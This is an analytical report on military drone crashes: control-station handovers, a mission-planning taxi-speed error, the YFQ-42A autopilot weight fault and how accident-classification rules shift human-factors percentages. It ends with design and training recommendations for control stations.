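The board president found that the pilot caused the crash by putting the checklist first and by failing to notice the warnings and recover in time. The crew's loss of situational awareness (their grasp of what the aircraft was doing) contributed substantially. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Released* also attributed the $11.1 million loss to the pilot's checklist handling and the missed warnings.

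The board used only one HFACS code, AE202 ("task misprioritization"), which HFACS classes as an unsafe act. The board's account also contains facts that would fit under other headings.

| Fact | Possible HFACS heading | Coded by the board? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot worked on the checklist while airspeed fell | Unsafe act: task misprioritization | Yes |
| Changing one preset sent all of them to the aircraft | Precondition: automation | No |
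| One command removed both the autopilot modes and the stall protection | Precondition: automation | No |
| No rule required the crews to discuss minimum altitudes | Organisational influence: procedures | No |

The board's finding is a fair account of the last minute. Once the pilot had taken manual control, he was responsible for pitch and airspeed, and he had several warnings. But the finding does not explain why an experienced crew was flying by hand with the nose high and no stall protection. A matching minimum altitude would have prevented the crash, and a manual mode that kept stall protection on very probably would have too. Lowering the nose in time would also have prevented it, and the board coded only the failure to do that. A search for the "automation" nanocode would therefore miss this crash, although it began with an autopilot climb that the crew did not understand.

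Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that the Reaper pilot, being on the ground, also lacked the physical signs of an approaching stall. Pilots on board learn to recognise one partly from the aircraft's movement, the sound of the air and the vibration of the engine, and candidates for a US private pilot's licence must show that they know these signs. These signs might have helped here because a pilot can notice them while reading a menu. But the station also had an audible warning for that purpose, and the sensor operator noticed the stall from the same room, so it is hard to say how much difference the physical signs would have made.

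### Handovers that stopped an engine

The wrong setting in Nevada only made the aircraft climb. In other handovers, the receiving station switched the engine off.

Williams describes an Army mission in which two Shadows crashed one after the other. The first aircraft's automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the accident had damaged the aircraft's antenna, so the command did not get through. The control station kept the command pending while it waited for an acknowledgment from the aircraft.

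The same station then took control of a second Shadow, which was approaching to land. The second aircraft then received the pending command, its engine stopped, and it crashed as well.

The crew had no clear indication that the command was still pending, and they had skipped some items on the checklist for taking over the second aircraft. Williams recorded both a display problem and a procedural error. It is unclear whether completing the skipped items would have revealed the pending command, so the procedural error may not have caused the crash.

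The station's software evidently sent the command to whichever aircraft the station was controlling, not the one the crew had meant. This mistake is nearly impossible in a crewed aircraft, because the engine switch connects only to that aircraft's own engine.

A Predator crashed during a handover because its crew did the checklist steps in the wrong order. They turned off both the engine and the stability augmentation system, which makes small, constant control corrections to keep the aircraft steady. The Predator immediately went into a dive. Williams classed this as a procedural error too, with no display problem. The crew did depart from the procedure, but the station also allowed them to turn off both systems in flight.

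The Coast Guard had a similar experience while testing the Altair, a relative of the Reaper. The fuel switch at the receiving station was apparently in the wrong position, so the engine died when that station took control. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine, which was the only difference from the other cases. Because the aircraft did not crash, a count of accidents would not include the event.

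External pilots have made the same kind of mistake with much simpler equipment. One Hunter pilot took over an aircraft without completing the checks on his control box, and a switch on the box was in the wrong position.

Two crashes also involved the throttle. Before a Reaper flight in Nevada in December 2012, someone had converted a control station from Predator to Reaper use and set up the pilot's throttle incorrectly. The U.S. Air Force board found that the pilot missed this because he had not run two checklists before taking control. He thought the engine had a problem, headed home early, let the aircraft get too slow, and stalled it. According to the U.S. Air Force, the 2023 Kanoya crash involved a kind of unplanned handover to a station whose throttle was at idle.

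In most of these cases, the wrong setting did no harm until the station gained control of the aircraft. The aircraft was flying normally before then, so the crew could have found the error only by checking the station. A skipped checklist item is therefore more dangerous than it looks at the time. An investigator can also easily look no further than the skipped item, because completing it would often have prevented the crash.

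Williams considered such accidents infrequent. They account for little of the overall accident rate, but they show a kind of failure that designers would have little reason to expect based on studies of crewed aircraft.

### Global Hawk, December 1999: a taxi speed of 155 knots

Planners program the Global Hawk's flights in advance, and its crew monitors them. On 6 December 1999, one of the aircraft had trouble regulating the temperature in its electronics compartment and, as programmed, diverted to an alternate airport. It landed normally, and the crew then commanded it to taxi.

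The crew did not know that the mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots, or 178 miles per hour, for that point on the route. The Global Hawk accelerated as instructed, could not make a turn, and ran off the runway. Its nose gear collapsed, and the aircraft suffered extensive damage.

Williams attributes the speed of 155 knots to a bug in the automated mission-planning software. Planners had a long time to find the error, but the people who checked the plan did not catch it. Work on a Global Hawk mission could begin up to 270 days before the flight, and mission planners became actively involved 90 days before. The schedule then set aside ten days for validation, starting 18 days before take-off.

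A long planning process does not guarantee that every value is checked thoroughly. Planners even had to program what the aircraft should do at airports where they did not expect it to land. An absurd taxi speed at an alternate airport could go unnoticed in a plan, and it would do no harm unless another problem diverted the aircraft there.

A pilot on board would have found it very hard to make this error, because the speed would have been obvious from the cockpit long before it became dangerous. The ground crew gave what looked like an ordinary taxi command, which did not show them the commanded speed of 155 knots.

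Williams also summarises Tvaryanas's more general criticism that Global Hawk operators did not closely monitor the mission-planning software and so were less able to deal with faults. The aircraft's status reports were in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that programmers use, and did not show trends, so an operator might not have been able to tell easily what a changed value meant or whether it was getting worse.

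Williams classed the crash as a human-factors accident because the planning process was complicated. He could have classed it as an aircraft failure, since the software was faulty. He had only three Global Hawk reports, so this decision determined whether the share of Global Hawk accidents involving human factors was 33 percent or zero.

### YFQ-42A, April 2026: the wrong weight and balance

The YFQ-42A is a jet-powered prototype from General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and the Reaper. It is part of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. It first flew in August 2025.

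On 6 April 2026 one of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the accident, and technical authorities approved changes to the software. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

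An autopilot needs these values to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. A heavier aircraft needs more lift, so it must fly faster or at a steeper angle to the air. If the centre of gravity is further back, the same movement of the controls usually turns the nose up or down more sharply. An autopilot with the wrong values can therefore correct too much or too little, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. The public statements do not give the direction of the error in the YFQ-42A's values.

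They also do not establish where the error came from. Someone may have entered the wrong amount of fuel or equipment, a programmer may have written a faulty formula, or the designers may not have allowed for the way the aircraft was loaded that day. The word "miscalculation" and the software fix suggest a problem in the program more than a data-entry error, though not conclusively, because programmers can also change software so that it rejects a bad entry. Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has blamed a data-entry error or a mistake by the crew.

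Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault was in a new, high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype. The company's three decades of experience with Predators and related aircraft did not include flying with this software.

The faulty software was the autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Separate "mission autonomy" software from two other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, chooses specific manoeuvres from a human operator's general directions. This is the software people usually mean when they talk about artificial intelligence in combat drones, and the published cause does not involve a bad tactical decision by it.

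The Air Force argued that it was better to accept risk during development and testing than in operations. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter purchases, described the programme as set up to learn, including by "failing forward". That is reasonable, and an improvement on the Predator, whose crews found faults in the control station after the aircraft had gone to war. Still, the Air Force found this fault by losing an aircraft in testing, and the public statements do not explain why nobody found it on the ground.

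The crash did not delay the programme for long. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, reported the first production contracts in June. By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

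### The same crashes under three counting rules

Recoding these crashes shows how much the share attributed to human factors depends on the counting rule. The recoding covers the Nevada crash of 2016, the second Shadow, the Predator handover, the Global Hawk and the YFQ-42A. It illustrates this with published facts and is not a new investigation.

Suppose first that a "human" cause is a mistake by the crew operating the aircraft, and a "machine" cause is a failed part or software that did something its designers did not intend. The Reaper's climb is then not a machine failure, because the autopilot worked as designed.

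| Crash | Any involvement | Main cause | Sole cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada Reaper | Human | Human | Human |
| Second Shadow | Human and machine | Either | Neither |
| Predator handover | Human | Human | Human |
| Global Hawk | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| YFQ-42A | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The crash of the second Shadow is the only one whose classification depends on the counting rule. The crew skipped checklist items, which makes it a human-factors crash. But a damaged antenna on the first Shadow had also kept the command pending, and the station then sent it to the wrong aircraft, which makes it a machine failure. An analyst who had to choose one main cause could defend either classification.

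If "human" also includes the people who planned the flight, designed the equipment and wrote the software, the Global Hawk crash counts as a human-factors accident as well as a machine failure, because programmers introduced the bug and planners did not notice the wrong speed. So does the YFQ-42A crash, whether the wrong weight came from a programmer, a designer or someone entering data. The Nevada and Predator crashes still count as "human", but the term may now refer to people other than the crew.

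| Counting rule | Human share, crew only | Human share, everyone included |
|---|---|---|
| Any involvement | 60% | 100% |
| Main cause | 40% to 60% | 40% to 100% |
| Sole cause | 40% | 40% |

The share under the strictest rule would rise from 40 to 80 percent if an analyst regarded a software fault purely as a programmer's mistake, not as a machine failure, and so attributed the Global Hawk and YFQ-42A crashes solely to human causes.

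These percentages don't represent drone accidents in general, because the five crashes were chosen for their handovers and automated functions. They do show that whose mistakes are counted can affect the result more than the counting rule does. When only the crew's mistakes count, moving from sole cause to any involvement raises the share by 20 percentage points. Under the any-involvement rule, including mistakes by planners, designers and programmers raises the share by 40 points.

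Published studies sometimes draw this line in different places, even within a single study. Williams excluded maintenance and the Shadow's landing-system failures from human factors but included the Global Hawk crash, although he identified no error by the flight crew. Each decision is defensible, but a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell that they rest on different ideas about whose errors count.

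The human-factors share of the Shadow mission also depends on how a database counts its two crashes. If it lists them as one accident, that accident has both human and mechanical causes, and the share under the any-involvement rule is 100 percent. If it lists them separately, the first is mechanical and the second is at least partly human, so the share is 50 percent.

### From flying errors to errors in preparation

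An external pilot who pushed the stick the wrong way when landing a Pioneer made the error in the last few seconds of the flight and could see its result. In most of these later crashes, the first error came earlier, and often from someone else. The Reaper's minimum altitude was in the station before the crew took control. The Shadow crashed because of a command its crew had sent to a different aircraft. The Global Hawk's planners had finished their work before the flight, and the YFQ-42A's fault probably dated from the development of its autopilot.

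This separates the person who makes an error from the person who has to deal with it. When a planner enters a wrong speed, the crew see the aircraft accelerate without knowing what number was entered, and the planner never sees it happen. A pilot flying with a stick at least has a chance to notice the mistake and reverse it.

An early crash of the Navy's Fire Scout, an uninhabited helicopter, shows how an error on the ground can bring down an aircraft whose software is working correctly. In November 2000, according to Williams, people handling the aircraft damaged its antennas before the flight, so its radar altimeter read 2 feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500. When the "land" command came, the helicopter descended 2 feet, to 498. The altimeter's reading then indicated that it had landed, so the control system shut down the engine, as it was designed to do after a landing.

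Nobody flew the helicopter badly, and a researcher could classify that crash under maintenance, aircraft failure, automation or crew procedure. A person on board would have known that the helicopter was nearly 500 feet up, but the program had no other way to check the altimeter reading.

Flying errors still contribute to crashes, alongside errors in preparation. The Nevada crash began with a stored setting and ended with a stall that the pilot could have prevented by lowering the nose. Skill-based errors were also the most common unsafe acts in Taranto's Air Force data. Three of Koch's four Army examples fit the newer pattern of preparation errors better, but they were chosen for a safety article and cannot show how common such errors are.

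Handing flying over from pilots to software also affects how accidents cluster. A fault in an autopilot program is present in every aircraft that runs the same version and can cause another crash whenever the same conditions arise, whereas one pilot's bad landing does not make the next pilot land badly. Accidents caused by such faults therefore fit the Poisson model poorly, because it assumes that accidents are independent. Shared faults are also easier to remove. General Atomics could correct the YFQ-42A's autopilot in the whole fleet with one software change, while a training course has to work on every pilot separately.

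## What the accident record can tell designers about sharing control with automation

The share of accidents attributed to human factors is of little use to control-station designers because it does not identify which display or switch to change. Individual crashes are more useful because investigators can often reconstruct the sequence of events, and a designer can look for the point where a different station would have interrupted it. As early as 2006, Williams named handovers and the automation of flight control as two of the main flight-control problems in drone accidents.

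NASA has sponsored design guidelines for civil drones. *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Hobbs and Shively, 2014) recommended that each guideline rest on evidence, include a testable standard for the control station, and leave designers free to choose how to meet it. Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall proposed a draft of the guidelines in 2016. Hobbs summarises that draft in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, and quotes remote pilots on their own errors and narrow escapes. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) raised many of the same issues for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

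### Six requirements for a control station

A control station should show an aircraft's commanded state beside its actual state. The Global Hawk's crew did not know that the plan called for a taxi speed of 155 knots, and the Reaper's crew in Nevada saw their aircraft climb before they knew why. If a display had shown "target 9,000 feet, preset minimum" next to the actual altitude, the climb would have looked much less like a malfunction. The station may also need to show how readings are changing. One of the pilots Hobbs quotes learned of a stuck throttle only when the aircraft was 300 feet past its commanded altitude. Another sometimes wrote down pitch and roll readings by hand to track which way they were moving, which a moving scale would have shown at a glance.

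Before a handover takes effect, the two stations should compare their settings and show the crews any difference. A mismatched minimum altitude triggered the Nevada crash, and a fuel switch in the wrong position apparently stopped the Altair's engine. Shively and colleagues also call for consistent settings. Hobbs describes a handover during ground checks in which the receiving station had the parking brake off and the power at 80 percent, and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Neither work settles how crews should confirm that the settings match. Software could do most of the comparison, but it would have to ignore trivial differences, or crews would learn to click past the warnings.

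If both stations can send commands for a while during a transfer of control, the receiving crew can confirm that its controls work before the other crew gives up control, but the two crews may send conflicting commands. If the first station disconnects before the second connects, nobody can command the aircraft for several seconds or longer. According to Hobbs, the Federal Aviation Administration has said it will not accept such gaps in future civil operations.

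When a lost link comes back, control can pass to the pilot in an unplanned handover that no checklist can cover. At Kanoya, the pilot's throttle was at idle when the link returned. A safer design might leave the autopilot in control until the pilot's controls match what the aircraft is doing.

The second Shadow crashed because of an engine-stop command left over from the first, so a station should cancel undelivered commands or at least display them. The NASA-sponsored guidelines call for feedback that the aircraft has received a command. Such feedback would have shown the Shadow's crew that the command had not got through, but the command would still have been waiting. A stronger rule would tie each command to one aircraft and give it an expiry time. Designers would have to allow for link delay, because a command sent by satellite can take a second or more to produce a visible response at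 the station.

Critical commands need protection from slips. A Predator crashed after its crew did checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off the engine and the stability system in flight. A pilot quoted by Hobbs stopped the engine while hurrying to lower the landing gear, because the two switches were side by side. The first Global Hawk lost went down after someone mistakenly sent a flight-termination message, which deliberately brings the aircraft down. Hobbs and Lyall recommend requiring two dissimilar actions for flight termination, with a sound and a visual warning before the command takes effect. The actions should differ because a pilot acting from habit can press one button twice almost as easily as once. The Predator crash is a reason to extend the rule to stopping the engine in flight.

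It is harder to design an override that is both quick and safe. The early Predator's autopilot was slow to switch off. The Reaper had a quicker command, but it also turned off the stall protection. A pilot should be able to take over with one action and either keep that protection or be told immediately that it is off. The guidelines favour short sequences for urgent tasks, and Hobbs lists failure to show the automation mode clearly as a known defect of control stations.

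A protection that stays on can also act wrongly if a sensor fails. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each described one event in which the crew stepped in during automated flight and one in which the system stepped in or signalled for help. Four of the nine system-initiated events were failures of air-data sensors, which supply readings such as airspeed. A stall protection that relies on a false airspeed could push the nose down unnecessarily, so the pilot needs a separate, deliberate way to switch it off.

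Designers should make the values that planners enter easy to check before anyone relies on them. Software that compared each entry with a sensible range would have flagged the Global Hawk's taxi speed, though it would miss a wrong but plausible figure, such as a slightly low fuel load. Some values also go out of date in flight, and a pilot may need to update the plan for a lost link as often as every ten minutes. Hobbs describes one outdated plan that would have sent the aircraft into terrain if the link had failed. The crew found the error during a handover, so handovers can catch errors as well as introduce them.

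None of these guidelines is legally binding. Shively and colleagues thought that most existing control stations could not gain approval under the rules for cockpits. The standards body ASTM has a project, *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, to define minimum requirements for stations whose crews cannot see the aircraft.

### More automation or better displays

One lesson engineers can draw from these accidents is that automation should do more of the flying, because crews make mistakes. The best evidence comes from take-off and landing, where errors accounted for most of the Hunter's and the Pioneer's human-factors accidents. The Shadow needs no external pilot. Virtually all remotely piloted aircraft need some automation anyway, because an aircraft that needed constant steering would be hard to fly by satellite, given the radio delay, and could not survive a lost link.

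Automation can help without being perfect. *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, a mid-2000s review by McCarley and Wickens, drew on experiments with automation that was sometimes wrong. Automation that was right more than about 80 percent of the time could still improve performance on both the automated task and the operators' other work. McCarley and Wickens cautioned that this threshold was approximate and that tolerance for errors depended on the task. The threshold cannot apply to landing, where a system that failed one time in five would lose too many aircraft. It is more relevant to functions such as alerts, which a crew can check before acting.

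Other researchers argue that automation moves errors elsewhere, and that crews need better displays and a clearer division of control. McCarley and Wickens note that automation often changes an operator's workload without reducing it. Suppose a drone comes into conflict with another aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours, and an alarm detects every conflict but also sounds falsely once every 50 hours. The crew would hear 20 false alarms for each real one and have to check them all on top of their other work.

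Crews may also work around automation that gets in their way. In one case that Hobbs describes, an aircraft wasted fuel by repeatedly turning for home after short breaks in its link. The pilot set the timer for the lost-link procedure to almost the length of the mission. This stopped the aircraft from turning back, but the procedure would have been of little use in a real loss of link.

In interviews by Grindley and colleagues, remote pilots mentioned displays more often than any other subject. When they described events in which the system had stepped in, they talked relatively more about working out what was wrong before choosing a response. This evidence is modest, because a remote pilot can hardly describe any event without mentioning a display, and because the two researchers who coded a sample of the interviews agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51.

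Experiments give firmer support for better displays. Hobbs reports simulator trials in which Rorie and colleagues compared a display that showed only other aircraft with one that also suggested a range of manoeuvres for avoiding them. With the suggestions, pilots reacted sooner, made smaller manoeuvres and lost safe separation less often and less severely. McCarley and Wickens describe an experiment in which a computer-generated grid laid over a slowly updating camera picture helped operators track a target. In both cases the computer did more, but the operator stayed in control and could see what the computer was doing.

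Airliners went through a similar change in the 1980s. Greater automation made them safer and more efficient, but it also led to data-entry errors and confusion about which mode the automation was in. Automation can therefore introduce new kinds of error and still reduce accidents overall. The case for more automation is strong for landing but weaker for the handover crashes, because another automated function with its own hidden settings could have given the crews something else to misunderstand.

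### Training, and a comparison with civil drones

The crashes also support the case for putting training and crew coordination first. The Nevada pilot did not follow the stall-recovery procedure, and crews had skipped checks before some of the handover accidents. Remote crews can be unsure who is in charge. Hobbs quotes a pilot who said that when something needs attention, "many people run to" the control station, because several of them feel responsible for the aircraft.

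*Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) bases its recommendation for training on civil accidents and incidents in Australia. The researchers reviewed 290 reports from May 2008 to December 2019 and found human factors to be a leading cause in 100 of them, or 34.5 percent. Skill errors were the most common type, and perceptual problems contributed more than in other sectors of aviation. The researchers found no causes at the supervisory or organisational levels of HFACS.

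The absence of organisational causes probably reflects how the accidents were reported more than how the organisations behaved. Investigators had examined only ten of the 290 cases. Pilots had reported the rest themselves, and a single researcher coded them. A pilot who hits a tree knows he misjudged the distance but may not think to mention that his employer never trained him to judge it.

The flying also differed greatly from military operations. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on pilots' skills, contrasts large military aeroplanes flown by teams with the small civil rotorcraft that one pilot often flies within sight. The civil pilot has to judge distance by eye, as the Pioneer's external pilots did, and has little reason to hand the aircraft to another station. Training in depth perception could have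 prevented many of the Australian accidents, but it would not have helped the Reaper crew that had the wrong minimum altitude. The 34.5 percent also can't be compared with the 60 percent for US military drones, because the 60 percent includes lesser human causes.

Figures on pilots' experience can make training look more effective than it is. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, examined 64 UK accident reports from April 2015 to July 2021. In 62 percent of the accidents, the operator had less than 20 hours on the type of drone. This would be strong evidence for more practice if such operators did a small part of the flying, but if they did about 62 percent of it, their accident rate would be no higher than that of other operators.

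What the training should contain is also unclear. The 2026 review describes an experiment with 30 people in which experienced pilots did no better than experienced video-game players at simulated drone landings. Conventional flying experience may therefore be a poor predictor of who can land a drone, although a simulated landing does not test judgement in an emergency or coordination within a crew.

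Training also cannot make up for information that the station does not provide, such as a warning that the Shadow has a command pending. ASSURE (2021), a university research group working for the Federal Aviation Administration, covered the division of tasks, station design and crew training in one project. This makes sense because instructors cannot decide what to teach until designers have decided what the crew will do.

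### Rescues and uses missing from accident files

Accident files contain few of the cases in which crews saved an aircraft. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, asked 23 remote pilots to recall hazardous events, including ones that someone had corrected, and collected 90. One pilot reached for the landing gear control and switched off the stability augmentation system instead. The aircraft banked 20 degrees and its nose dropped 5 degrees, but the pilot recovered. An accident count would omit this event but include the Predator crew's similar mistake, which ended in a crash.

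Automation also saves aircraft from crews' oversights. Another pilot flew an aircraft behind a mountain peak that blocked the link for about a second. The aircraft switched to its emergency plan, and the pilot had "luckily" loaded the correct one.

Accident records can mislead designers because they leave out the failures that crews recover from. Suppose an automated function fails 100 times and the crew saves the aircraft 99 times. The accident file will contain only the case in which the crew failed. A designer who removed the manual controls to prevent that error could lose the other 99 aircraft as well. Shively and colleagues cite observations of airline pilots, who made errors fairly often but quickly corrected most of them. They suspect that remote pilots find this harder, but accident records cannot show whether they do.

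Accident files also omit how often crews use each function. In this invented example, a fleet has both automatic and manual landings.

| Landing method | Landings | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| By hand | 2,000 | 4 | 2.0 |

The automatic system accounts for 71 percent of the landing accidents, yet it is four times safer per landing.

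Counting landings is still not enough if crews take over when the automatic approach goes wrong, as the pilot did at Kanoya. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 manual landings began that way and included three of the four accidents. Counting those landings against the automatic system gives it 13 accidents in 20,500 attempts, or 0.63 per 1,000. The landings that crews planned to fly by hand from the start have one accident in 1,500, or 0.67 per 1,000, so the automatic system's advantage almost disappears.

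Counting accidents is also a slow way to find out whether a redesign worked. The Reaper averaged 5.4 Class A mishaps a year in 2015–21. If a confusing display caused a tenth of them, it would cause about 2.2 in four years. Under the Poisson model, the chance of having no such accidents in four years would be 12 percent even if nobody changed the display. Four years without one after a redesign would therefore suggest that the redesign worked but would not prove it.

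Designers could learn much sooner from a simulator than from accident records whether a new display works better than the old one, because many crews could face the same fault with each. Hobbs and Shively recommend simulations, mock-ups and a systematic search for possible human errors during development. They consider it no longer acceptable to put an immature system into service and learn its faults from accidents.

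### Incident reports, automation logs and a scheme for drones

Reports of incidents and near misses would supply some of the missing cases. In the 1940s, researchers asked pilots to recall their errors and found that many reflected poor cockpit design. This work led to standard cockpit layouts. Hobbs and colleagues used the same method because drone pilots had sent relatively few reports to NASA's aviation incident system. Their pilots described problems including mode errors, outdated lost-link plans and trouble with handovers. Such accounts can reveal a fault before it destroys an aircraft, but not how common it is, because pilots choose which events to describe.

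Investigators could time the Nevada crew's actions to the second. Control stations would have to log the same data on uneventful flights to show how often crews used altitude hold without trouble and how often they overrode it and landed safely. A useful log would contain the active automation modes, the commanded and actual values, the source of each change, the warnings, and both stations' settings at a handover. Crews would probably accept such logging more readily if their commanders could not use it to discipline them, a rule that already applies to privileged safety evidence.

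Classification schemes could also record more of what happened. An HFACS code gives the type of human cause but not when it occurred. El Safany and Bromfield adapted the Accident Route Matrix, originally a scheme for military accidents, to drones. The matrix places events on a grid, with levels based on HFACS up the side and time along the bottom. It includes equipment and environmental causes, so an analyst can place an automation fault or a failed link in sequence with the crew's actions. Another section covers the response to the hazard and its outcome.

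El Safany and Bromfield compared the matrix with HFACS and with AcciMap, which charts the decisions and events behind an accident on six levels. They found AcciMap better suited to studying one accident in detail than to comparing dozens, because it has no fixed categories. They faulted HFACS for leaving out automation. This criticism is unfair to the US military version, which has a code for automation, though coders have seldom used it.

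The timeline is the more valuable addition. For the second Shadow, it would show a designer that the engine-stop command was already pending when the crew took control, and that the station could have warned them then. Analysts might still disagree about how to fill in the matrix, as they do with HFACS.

In 35 of the 64 UK accidents (55 percent), the operator did not attempt a recovery. Some of those operators may have been slow to react, but others may have had no time or no working controls. Analysts could make the matrix more useful to designers by recording whether a recovery was possible. They could also apply it to incidents that ended safely, because accident records leave out most of the recoveries that worked.
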